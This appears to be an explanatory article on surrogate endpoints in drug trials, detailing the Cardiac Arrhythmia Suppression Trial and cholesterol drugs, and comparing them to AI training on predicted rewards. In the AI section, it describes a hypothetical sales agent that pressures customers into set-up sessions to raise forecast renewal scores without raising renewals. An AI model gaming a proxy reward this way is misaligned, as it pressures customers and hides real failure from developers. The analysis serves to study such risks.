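# Surrogate Endpoint Failures in Medicine and What They Show About Rewarding Predicted Outcomes

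## What are surrogate endpoints and predicted rewards?

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, because researchers expect the measurement to predict that outcome. For example, a trial may judge a drug by how much it lowers cholesterol instead of how many heart attacks it prevents. Over decades of use, surrogates have brought many drugs to patients years sooner, but some drugs that improved the measurement left patients no better off or more likely to die. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they train a system whose work succeeds or fails long after training has to end. They can score the system on a prediction of the result, which is called a predicted reward.

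### Biomarkers, outcomes and stand-ins

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research, maintain a shared glossary of the medical terms. That glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or the body's response to a treatment. Examples include blood pressure, tumour size on a scan and heart rhythm. A clinical endpoint, unlike a biomarker, measures how a person "feels, functions, or survives". Clinical endpoints include death, stroke, a painful fracture and serious loss of sight.

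A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it in place of a clinical endpoint. A blood pressure reading can be a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, but at a routine check-up it is only a biomarker. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, pointed out that lowering a raised blood pressure has no immediate benefit for the patient. It matters because earlier trials had shown that it prevents strokes and heart attacks, so makers of new blood pressure drugs need only show that the drugs lower blood pressure.

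Improvement on some early measurements is a benefit in itself. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for judging surrogates, lists exercise tolerance and the frequency of chest pain as intermediate endpoints. A drug that lets someone with heart failure walk further has helped that person, even if they live no longer. Lowering cholesterol, however, helps a patient only if it prevents harm such as a heart attack.

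### Why trials of survival are large and slow

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or a control group. Dumas and Stensrud (2025) note in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* that randomization balances the two groups on average, even on traits that nobody recorded. A difference in deaths too large to be luck therefore points to the treatment as the cause. The method works only if recruiters cannot foresee the next assignment, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, warns that sealed envelopes fail when someone can read them against a light.

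The control group often takes a placebo, which *The Definition of Placebo in the Informed Consent Forms of Clinical Trials* defines as an inert substance that looks as much like the real product as possible. The resemblance helps keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the real product, since that knowledge could affect the symptoms patients report and the care doctors give.

How many patients does such a trial need? Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual formula for a measurement such as blood pressure:

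n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, σ is the standard deviation (how widely patients vary) and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two z values depend on the risk of error the researchers will tolerate. A 5 percent risk of a false positive gives z₁ = 1.96, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect gives z₂ = 0.842. Hickey and colleagues use the invented example of a trial testing whether watermelon extract lowers blood pressure by 7 points after six weeks, with a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives 2 × 100 × 7.85 / 49, or just over 32, so each group needs 33 patients.

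Now suppose the trial counts deaths, and that 10 percent of untreated patients die within five years but only 8 percent of those given the drug do. This reduction of one fifth is optimistic. *Challenges in conducting clinical trials in nephrology*, a report from a conference of kidney disease specialists, concluded that trials are unlikely to find reductions in major outcomes much above 20 percent, even where a drug has large effects on biomarkers. With the same tolerance for error, the matching formula for proportions requires about 3,200 patients per group. That is nearly a hundred times as many patients, and researchers must follow them for five years instead of six weeks.

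A company that wanted a faster result could stop the trial after one year. If deaths accrue evenly, about 2 percent of the untreated patients and 1.6 percent of the treated ones will have died by then, and the trial would need about 17,300 patients per group. Both versions of the trial would count roughly 600 deaths. The ability to detect a difference depends on the number of deaths, so researchers must either enroll many patients or wait longer. Hickey and colleagues describe a real trial with the same constraint, which compared ten-year survival after two types of heart bypass surgery. Its planners expected 25 percent of patients to die in one group and 20 percent in the other, wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference, and calculated that they needed 2,928 patients in total.

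Trials report such results as ratios. Relative risk divides the probability of an event in the treated group by the probability in the control group, so the imaginary drug above has a relative risk of 8/10, or 0.8. A value above 1 means events are more likely with treatment. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two groups among people who have not yet had one. Dumas and Stensrud give a case in which 5 percent of surviving untreated patients and 2.5 percent of surviving treated patients have an event each year. The hazard ratio is 0.5, while the relative risk over five years is about 0.53. The gap between the two figures is small when events are rare and grows as they become more common.

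Neither ratio measures how much risk a patient faces. In another of Dumas and Stensrud's examples, the same hazard ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an improvement in five-year survival of 5.8 percentage points in healthier patients and 14.9 points in sicker ones.

Ellenberg adds that, besides making trials faster and smaller, a surrogate may be cheaper or less invasive to observe. It can also give a more precise estimate of a drug's effect, because some patients in a long cancer trial die of something else and others receive further treatments that make the groups harder to compare. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming similarly note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many factors besides the drug influence how long a patient lives, which reduces the effect that a trial can be expected to show.

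An extra year of trials can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the patent keeps running, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). The Institute cites a 2015 estimate that each year cut from the time a drug takes to reach the market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Patients with a fatal disease may also die before a survival trial ends.

### Three uses of a measurement

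Doctors and researchers use the same biomarkers for different purposes, and much of the trouble with surrogates comes from treating evidence that a biomarker works for one purpose as evidence that it works for another.

One use of a biomarker is to forecast the course of a patient's disease. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, tends to be higher in men whose prostate cancer will go badly. In *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Fleming and Powers (2012) accept that this correlation is enough to make PSA useful for diagnosis and prognosis. The forecast can be right even if PSA itself does no harm.

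Researchers may instead want to know whether a drug is active in the body. People with cystic fibrosis have unusually salty sweat, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists sweat chloride as a way to check the response to drugs that act on the faulty protein behind the disease. A fall in chloride can help a company choose a dose, but it does not establish that patients will breathe more easily or live longer.

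For a biomarker to stand in for the outcome, the drug's effect on the biomarker has to predict the drug's effect on the patient. This requirement is much stricter than those for other uses of biomarkers, because a biomarker can predict patients' outcomes well and respond to the drug without meeting it. The Prentice criterion, a formal version from 1989, requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. In the National Academies' *Presentation by Thomas Fleming*, Fleming, a biostatistician, remarked that biomarkers are controversial as surrogates but not in their other uses.

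Fleming and Powers sort endpoints into four levels by the evidence behind them. Clinical endpoints such as death are at the top, followed by validated surrogates. The third level is surrogates "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", which can support accelerated approval, a provisional route to market in the United States. Mere correlates, such as PSA, are at the bottom. A surrogate is validated only for a particular disease and class of drugs. Haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is a validated surrogate for the damage that type 2 diabetes does to small blood vessels, but not for heart attacks.

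### Rewards that arrive before the outcome

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or placing orders. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action. In a language model, the policy is a very large set of adjustable numbers that make some replies more probable than others. A reward is a score for what the agent did. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual formal model, in which, at each step, the agent observes the current state of its task, the policy produces an action, and the state changes. Training adjusts the numbers in the policy to maximize the total reward the agent can expect. The developer's real aim affects training only through the reward.

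Sometimes a developer can compute the reward directly, for instance by checking the answer to a sum. When that is impossible, the developer can train a second system, called a reward model, to estimate the reward. Many reward models estimate how a human judge would rate a reply, but a reward model can also predict a future outcome.

Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software by annual subscription and wants to train an AI agent to handle sales conversations. The company cares whether customers renew after a year. Training takes 200 rounds, each with new conversations from the latest version of the agent. If the developers waited for the renewals in every round, training would take 200 years. Instead, they use the records of past customers to build a model that forecasts renewal from facts available on the day of the sale: the plan, the discount, the number of users, and whether the customer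 booked a set-up session. The agent receives a reward of 0.8 for a sale with a forecast of 0.8, and training can finish in days.

The forecast may be very accurate for the customers in the records, whom human salespeople signed up. Perhaps those who booked a set-up session renewed more often because they were already keener on the product. An agent rewarded for set-up sessions could pressure every customer into booking one, and the forecasts would rise whether or not renewals did.

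A single renewal, besides taking a year to arrive, gives little indication of which of the agent's many messages caused it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks lengthen. It also describes the reward models that researchers build to score intermediate steps. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve their users' long-term well-being, observes that well-being is slow to appear and hard to measure at scale, so developers train on quick substitutes such as engagement and helpfulness.

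Predictions can make good rewards. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent whenever the probability it assigned to the correct solution rose. Agents trained this way became better at seeking information than agents rewarded only for the final result. But the method requires knowing the correct solution during training, and in the sales company's case nobody yet knows who will renew.

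*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests how language models run parts of a business over about 90 days. Optimizing a daily score for restocking single items raised the score but lowered the 90-day profit. Orders that looked right for one item on one morning did not account for minimum-order fees, ageing stock or the cash shared by all the items.

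The resemblance to drug trials is easy to set out:

| Drug development | AI training | The sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate drug | Candidate behaviour | A way of selling |
| Surrogate endpoint | Predicted reward | Forecast probability of renewal |
| Survival | Delayed outcome | Renewal after a year |
| Drug selection | Training | Adjusting the agent towards higher forecasts |

The correspondence between surrogate endpoints and predicted rewards is a hypothesis to be tested. A drug company chooses among a limited number of compounds, while AI training makes many small adjustments, each based on the score. Drug failures are evidence about AI training only to the extent that the same causes operate in both, and testing that requires experiments on AI systems as well as medical records.

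The medical cases also differ in whether the drug was already on the market and how doctors were using it, details that short retellings tend to leave out. Serious liver risks forced troglitazone, a diabetes drug, off the market. Encainide and flecainide, two heart-rhythm drugs, were also on the market, but DeMets and colleagues stress that doctors were giving them off-label (for an unapproved purpose) to hundreds of thousands of heart attack patients a year. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that the drugs tripled the death rate. Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, never reached the market because researchers halted its main trial when patients taking it died at a higher rate than those who weren't.

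Troglitazone is the only one of these drugs that a regulator approved for a use that turned out to be too dangerous. Doctors inferred on their own that the heart-rhythm drugs would lengthen life because they steadied the heartbeat. Torcetrapib's developer relied on a misleading surrogate, but a trial that counted deaths revealed the error before the drug went on sale.

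## What happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial?

Many heart attack survivors develop ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They often don't feel them. By the 1980s researchers had followed large groups of survivors, and Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that patients with frequent premature beats had a higher risk of death regardless of how well their hearts pumped. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 8 to 15 percent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably from an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

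Drugs called antiarrhythmics could suppress the premature beats. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recounts that doctors inferred the drugs should reduce the risk of sudden death, because the beats meant a higher risk. Many doctors were so sure of this that they thought it unethical to test it by giving some patients a placebo.

There were already reasons to doubt that the drugs saved lives. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 review of the accumulated trials, which found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths, but they affect the heart in many ways besides correcting its rhythm. The registry entry gives possible reasons why trials of the other drugs found no benefit. Most were small, did not select patients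 with frequent premature beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Doctors also knew that antiarrhythmics could cause arrhythmias. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) surveyed university cardiologists, and 98 percent of the 65 who answered had seen a patient's arrhythmia get worse on one of these drugs.

### What the FDA approved

Encainide and flecainide suppressed premature beats better than the older drugs. DrugFuture, a database of drug approvals, lists flecainide as approved on 31 October 1985. The FDA approved encainide in December 1986.

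The evidence for both approvals was about heart rhythm. *B-M's Enkaid Should Be Approved for Symptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmias*, in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, describes the meeting at which the FDA's outside advisers unanimously backed encainide. They relied on four trials with about 450 patients in total. In one, 125 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for two weeks, and the median number of premature beats fell by 86 percent on the highest dose and rose by 11 percent on placebo. Two weeks was far too short to learn anything about survival.

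According to Maloney, the labels of both drugs covered immediately life-threatening arrhythmia. They also covered milder ventricular arrhythmia that caused symptoms, but only if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the known risk of making the rhythm worse. Neither label covered patients without symptoms.

DeMets and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the prescribing as off-label. The label covered flecainide for heart attack survivors with troublesome palpitations, but not for those with no symptoms. At a 1991 congressional hearing, which the Pink Sheet also covered, the FDA's Robert Temple said the agency had struggled to restrain the drugs' advertising because the use it thought the companies were overemphasizing "was, in fact, an approved indication". An FDA reviewer had called Bristol-Myers' launch material for encainide "totally unbalanced and unacceptable",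 but the company changed little more than the first page before going ahead. After the trial, the FDA withdrew the milder indication for both drugs. As with troglitazone, the agency had approved them for a use that proved too dangerous.

The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989, but nobody seems to have counted how many of them had no symptoms. Maloney adds that the drugs had become extremely popular for suppressing benign premature beats and for treating arrhythmias of the upper chambers, which the labels did not cover. Only a quarter of the cardiologists who received a national questionnaire answered it. About half of those who did said they would give some antiarrhythmic to patients like those in the trial, and their usual first choice was a beta-blocker.

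### A pilot study that counted beats

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, began with a pilot study in 1982. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* summarizes the design. Researchers screened 4,000 people who had recently had heart attacks and enrolled 502 of them. They compared encainide, flecainide, moricizine, the antidepressant imipramine, and a placebo. A treatment succeeded if it cut premature beats by at least 70 percent and runs of consecutive premature beats by at least 90 percent.

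| Treatment | Patients in whom it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | 83% |
| Encainide | 70% |
| Moricizine | 66% |
| Imipramine | 52% |
| Placebo | 37% |

More than a third of patients appeared to respond to a placebo. Premature beats vary a great deal from day to day, and the researchers had chosen patients with many beats on an earlier recording, so a later recording was likely to show fewer. A doctor who prescribed a drug and saw the beats disappear could easily credit the drug with a change that would have happened anyway. A doctor could also mistakenly blame a drug's toxicity for a serious event such as death or heart failure, since 19 percent of the placebo group had such an event within a year.

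Patients tolerated encainide and flecainide well, with fewer adverse effects than on placebo. But the pilot was too small to show whether either drug affected survival. If its 502 patients were split evenly, each group had about 100. At the death rates later found in the main trial, about three patients would die on placebo and eight on each drug over ten months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute found the pilot encouraging, dropped imipramine and planned a trial of 4,400 patients.

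### How the main trial chose its patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable recorder. The trial excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives the patients' average age as 61 and their average ejection fraction as 40 percent. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, which is more than half in a healthy heart.

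Doctors first tested the drugs openly on each patient. They gave a drug, recorded the heartbeat, and tried another dose or drug if the premature beats continued. Patients entered the main comparison only if one of the drugs suppressed these beats. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue on that drug or take a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Epstein, Bigger and colleagues (1991) report in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* that patients with only partial suppression went into a separate substudy.

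By 30 March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 patients and randomized 1,727 of them (75 percent). It assigned 1,455 of those to encainide, flecainide or placebo, and the other 272 to moricizine or placebo.

This procedure favoured the drugs because everyone who took one in the randomized comparison had already shown the improvement that was supposed to save lives. It also excluded anyone who died during the open testing, so an early death caused by a drug would not have counted against the drug.

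### The deaths

The trial's safety board, which was independent of the investigators and the manufacturers, reviewed the data on 11 April 1989. Far more patients had died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs before the end of the month. They published the first figures that August in *Preliminary report* (1989) and a fuller count in 1991.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
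|---|---|---|
| **1989 count: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 | 22 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |
| **1991 count: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 | 26 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |

In the 1989 count, 7.7 percent of the treated patients and 3.0 percent of the placebo patients had died after an average of ten months, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), which is often rounded up to a tripling of the death rate. The relative risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest was 3.6.

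The totals differ because the first report used the data available on 30 March, some weeks before the drugs were stopped. The later count had 43 more patients and 11 more deaths, and its relative risk was slightly lower, at about 2.4. Some deaths must also have changed category, because the number attributed to arrhythmia in the drug group rose by at least ten, although only seven more patients in that group had died. Deciding why someone died suddenly at home takes judgement, so the count of all deaths is more reliable.

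Doctors had almost no warning that the drugs were dangerous. Non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure, chest pain and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the manufacturers' existing records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the drugs contained no sign of the danger. The excess deaths continued throughout the trial, so a doctor who watched a patient closely in the first days of treatment, when doctors expected drug-induced arrhythmias to appear, would have missed most of the risk.

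The results for each drug alone are less certain. *Flecainide Acetate Prescribing Information*, the current US label on PrescriberPoint, reports that 16 of 315 patients on flecainide died or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 7 of 309 on its matching placebo.

### The third drug

In April 1989 moricizine showed no significant excess of deaths, but few patients had taken it. The investigators continued with moricizine alone in a second trial, CAST-II, and changed the rules to recruit patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists the changes. Patients now had to enter between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack and have an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less. More serious arrhythmias no longer disqualified them, and doctors could use a higher dose.

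The most useful change in CAST-II was to the testing phase. In the first trial, every patient had openly received a drug during this phase. CAST-II instead compared moricizine with placebo from the start, in a 14-day phase with 1,325 patients. Patients on moricizine had an excessive rate of cardiac death during those two weeks. The longer phase had little chance of showing a survival benefit, and the investigators stopped the trial in August 1991. Under the original design, patients who died in the first two weeks would have died before randomization and been left out of the comparison with placebo.

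### Why the drugs killed

All three drugs block sodium channels, the pores that let sodium rush into heart muscle cells to start each beat. Blocking some of the channels makes it harder for a stray premature beat to begin, but it also slows the electrical signal as it spreads through the muscle. In damaged muscle, a slow signal can die out along one path, take another path around, and return to tissue that has recovered enough to fire again. The signal may then keep circulating, and the heart may quiver instead of pumping.

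*Proarrhythmic response to sodium channel blockade* (1991) explored this with a theoretical model. After each beat there is a short window in which a premature beat can set off a circulating signal, and sodium channel blockers lengthen that window. In the model, the action that suppressed premature beats also made the heart more vulnerable to any that remained. A patient could therefore have far fewer premature beats and still be in more danger. The added vulnerability is an off-target effect, meaning that it affects the outcome without acting through the surrogate.

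Other evidence suggests that a poor blood supply to the heart, or ischaemia, made the drugs more dangerous. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reviews experiments on dogs given flecainide. In dogs with a sudden blockage of blood flow, the drug caused arrhythmias at concentrations that doctors aim for in patients. In dogs whose heart attacks had healed, it took concentrations about 20 times as high. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites a CAST analysis that found a similar pattern in patients. Encainide or flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, which tends to leave more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply again, and by 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave attack.

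A further analysis of CAST found that similar numbers of patients in the drug and placebo groups had an ischaemic event, but many more of these events were fatal in the drug group. Perhaps the drugs made heart attacks harder to survive rather than more common. They also weaken the heart's contraction, which could explain why 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

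This evidence is inconclusive because researchers looked for these patterns after they knew the result, and some of the subgroups contained few deaths. The 1991 report concluded that the mechanism was unknown. Ischaemia is now the leading explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The explanation still matters because flecainide is still in use. Bristol-Myers Squibb took encainide off general sale in 1991, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bristol-Myers to Stop Selling Heart Medicine* (1991) reported. The following year the FDA approved flecainide for certain arrhythmias of the upper chambers in people without structural heart disease. In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors have since applied the CAST result too broadly, to patients with stable coronary disease or inherited heart muscle disorders whom the trial never studied.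 More than a third of the CAST patients had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, which would be unusual now. The newer evidence is mostly observational and conflicting. In one group of patients with stable coronary disease, those on flecainide died less often than those on other antiarrhythmics. In another group, patients with obstructed arteries did markedly worse on flecainide and related drugs than on sotalol. Doctors chose which drug each patient received in both groups, so Karakasis and colleagues treat the findings as grounds for new trials, not for a change in practice.

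### Patients who respond are different

Pratt and Moye found that the placebo group in CAST had a surprisingly low rate of arrhythmic death, about the same as in earlier trials of heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. The low rate more likely reflects which patients got into the trial than a lucky placebo group that made the drugs look bad by comparison. Both groups had passed through the same selection, and patients were assigned to them at random.

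The investigators later tested this by comparing 1,778 patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The easily suppressed group had 41 percent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, such as earlier heart failure, the difference was still 34 percent. The analysis pooled patients from both trials, including those who went on to take placebo. Ease of suppression was, at least in part, a sign of a healthier heart.

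If a hospital in the 1980s had given everyone flecainide and kept careful records, those records would have shown that patients whose premature beats disappeared outlived those whose beats continued. Doctors would naturally have concluded that suppressing the beats saves lives, even though the drug was killing some of the patients who responded to it. Only a comparison with similar patients on placebo could have revealed the harm.

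Premature beats also predicted death less well in this population than doctors had assumed. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, found that patients with more premature beats at the start died more often if they took encainide or flecainide, but found no such relationship in the placebo group. That group had only 26 deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests, so they could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the placebo results did not support the belief that had led doctors to treat premature beats.

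### How many people died?

Estimates of the drugs' national death toll vary widely. At the 1991 hearing, Representative Ted Weiss cited up to 3,000 deaths, based on an informal survey of cardiologists. Journalist Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* put the number at more than 50,000 over two years. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year and adds that the drugs killed more Americans annually than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About 47,000 Americans died in combat there, so this comparison implies a yearly toll nearly twice Moore's.

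Such estimates depend on how many people faced the risk seen in CAST, which found 4.6 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months. If all 200,000 people taking the two drugs had faced that risk, the drugs would have killed roughly 11,000 a year. But many of those people had never had a heart attack, or were taking the drug for a different arrhythmia. If a quarter of them resembled the CAST patients and the rest came to no harm, the toll would be about 2,800 a year. The true share is unknown. The toll could reach 25,000 a year only if there were far more users, or if older antiarrhythmics, which CAST did not test, were just as lethal. Moore's claim does concern antiarrhythmic drugs in general.

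Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for excess deaths from the two drugs in national statistics. The age-adjusted rate of coronary death fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. They found no increase as sales of the drugs rose and no sudden drop when sales fell by 75 percent after CAST. They calculated that an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been visible.

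Their test has two weaknesses. It could not have detected an excess of two or three thousand deaths among so many coronary deaths. Also, total sales of this broad class of antiarrhythmics were falling slightly before CAST, so the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were equally dangerous, the switch would not have changed the national death rate. They were also defending an approval system that at least one of them had worked in, since Pratt had chaired the FDA's advisory committee on heart drugs. Several thousand deaths in all is a plausible estimate for encainide and flecainide. The claims of tens of thousands a year depend on untested assumptions.

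### Other drugs, and a device that worked

The FDA's advisers took CAST as evidence about other antiarrhythmics too. Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reports that in October 1989 they voted seven to three to restrict two related drugs awaiting approval. They also wanted the labels of older antiarrhythmics to state that no drug of this kind had been shown to reduce mortality. Lauer writes that most trials in the following years found that antiarrhythmics increased deaths.

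Amiodarone works differently from the drugs tested in CAST. A European trial gave it or a placebo to 1,486 heart attack survivors with weak hearts. After 21 months, the amiodarone group had 35 percent fewer deaths from arrhythmia but just as many deaths overall. Even deaths from a particular cause can therefore be a misleading substitute for overall survival.

Drugs for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, had similarly disappointing results. Milrinone makes the heart contract more forcefully, and short studies had found that it improved blood flow and exercise capacity. In the PROMISE trial, published in 1991, it raised mortality by 28 percent among 1,088 patients with severe heart failure. Flosequinan, which widens blood vessels, reached the US market after trials showed that patients taking it could exercise for longer. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1993, within a year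 of approval, when a larger trial found more deaths among patients taking it. Flosequinan is a less clear case of a failed surrogate than encainide, because some patients might accept a shorter life to be able to walk further, whereas a more regular heart recording is not a benefit in itself.

Researchers who judged treatments by their effect on premature beats could also miss one that worked. Maloney observed that beta-blockers improved survival after a heart attack in a way that seemed unrelated to suppressing premature beats.

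An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock if a lethal arrhythmia begins, but it does not prevent premature beats. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reports a trial of 196 heart attack survivors with weak hearts and short runs of rapid ventricular beats. About 30 percent of such patients normally died within two years. Those who received a defibrillator survived longer than those on conventional treatment. In a second trial, which selected patients by a previous heart attack and an ejection fraction of 30 percent or less, the device reduced deaths by 31 percent. If the researchers had judged the device by the number of premature beats, they would have had no reason to expect any benefit.

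## Why did some drugs that improved cholesterol fail to help patients?

Cholesterol has a more mixed record as a surrogate than premature beats, which failed for every drug in CAST. Statins lower cholesterol and save lives. Other drugs improved cholesterol levels without preventing heart attacks, and a few raised the death rate. The results depended on which type of cholesterol a drug changed and what else it did in the body.

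### Why LDL and HDL both looked like good surrogates

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry it to the body's tissues. Some of these particles lodge in artery walls and help form plaques, which can rupture and cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles pick up cholesterol, including some from artery walls, and return it to the liver. Laboratories report how much cholesterol each type of particle holds, in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

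LDL and HDL levels both predict heart disease. Children who inherit two faulty copies of the gene for the LDL receptor, which removes LDL from the blood, have extremely high LDL and can have heart attacks before adulthood. Higher HDL, in contrast, is associated with lower risk. The Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, which pooled 68 studies of about 300,000 people in 2009, found that each additional 15 mg/dL of HDL was associated with a 22 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease after adjustment for other risk factors. Researchers had a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism for each measurement, as cardiologists had for premature heartbeats.

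### The first cholesterol drugs

The Coronary Drug Project, which began in the 1960s, enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. It randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of five treatments that researchers expected to lower cholesterol: a high or low dose of oestrogen, dextrothyroxine (a mirror-image form of a thyroid hormone), clofibrate, or very high doses of the vitamin niacin.

The investigators stopped three of the five treatments early. High-dose oestrogen increased non-fatal cardiovascular complications. Low-dose oestrogen showed no sign of benefit, and the death rate was trending higher than on placebo. Among men on dextrothyroxine, 14.8 percent had died when the investigators stopped it, compared with 12.5 percent on placebo.

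Clofibrate and niacin were tested until the end of the trial. Clofibrate lowered total cholesterol by about 6 percent and niacin by about 10 percent, but five-year mortality was 20.0 percent on clofibrate, 21.2 percent on niacin and 20.9 percent on placebo. Niacin did reduce non-fatal heart attacks. When researchers traced the men about 15 years after they enrolled, mortality was 11 percent lower in the former niacin group than in the placebo group. Most of the men had stopped taking niacin years earlier, so it is unclear how much of that difference the drug caused.

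Without a placebo group, the project's clofibrate results would also have been misleading. Of the men who took at least 80 percent of their clofibrate, 15.0 percent died within five years, compared with 24.6 percent of those who took less. The placebo group had similar death rates, at 15.1 and 28.2 percent. Men who took their capsules faithfully were healthier or more careful in other ways, just as CAST patients with easily suppressed beats had healthier hearts.

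The World Health Organization sponsored a trial of clofibrate in more than 10,000 men with raised cholesterol and no known heart disease. Cholesterol fell by about 9 percent and non-fatal heart attacks by about a quarter. If the investigators had counted only heart attacks, they would have judged the drug a success. But during treatment, 47 percent more men died in the clofibrate group than in the comparable placebo group, and the excess deaths came from a range of causes other than heart disease. Most of the excess disappeared after the men stopped taking the drug, which suggests that clofibrate had caused it.

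In 1990 Matthew Muldoon, Stephen Manuck and Karen Matthews pooled six trials of diets and drugs, including the WHO trial, covering nearly 25,000 men. Coronary deaths tended to fall with treatment, but total deaths did not, partly because deaths from accidents, suicide and violence rose. Low cholesterol might itself have been dangerous, some of the drugs might have been toxic, or the rise might have been due to chance. Trials of clofibrate could not separate these explanations, because everyone who took it was exposed to both lower cholesterol and the drug's other effects.

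### Torcetrapib

By the early 2000s, statins had made low LDL common, and drug companies turned to raising HDL. They targeted cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL and other particles. Blocking CETP raises HDL and usually lowers LDL. Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE.

ILLUMINATE randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, half to torcetrapib and half to a placebo. All of them also took atorvastatin, a statin, at whatever dose brought their LDL down to the target. The main outcome was the time to a first major cardiovascular event, meaning death from coronary disease, a non-fatal heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for unstable chest pain.

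After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1 percent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 percent. No drug then on the market could match that rise in HDL. Yet Pfizer halted the trial in December 2006 and abandoned the drug, which no regulator had approved. In the final count, 93 patients died on torcetrapib and 59 died without it, a hazard ratio of 1.58 (95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). For major cardiovascular events, the hazard ratio was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44). This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a measurement associated with better health but makes patients worse off.

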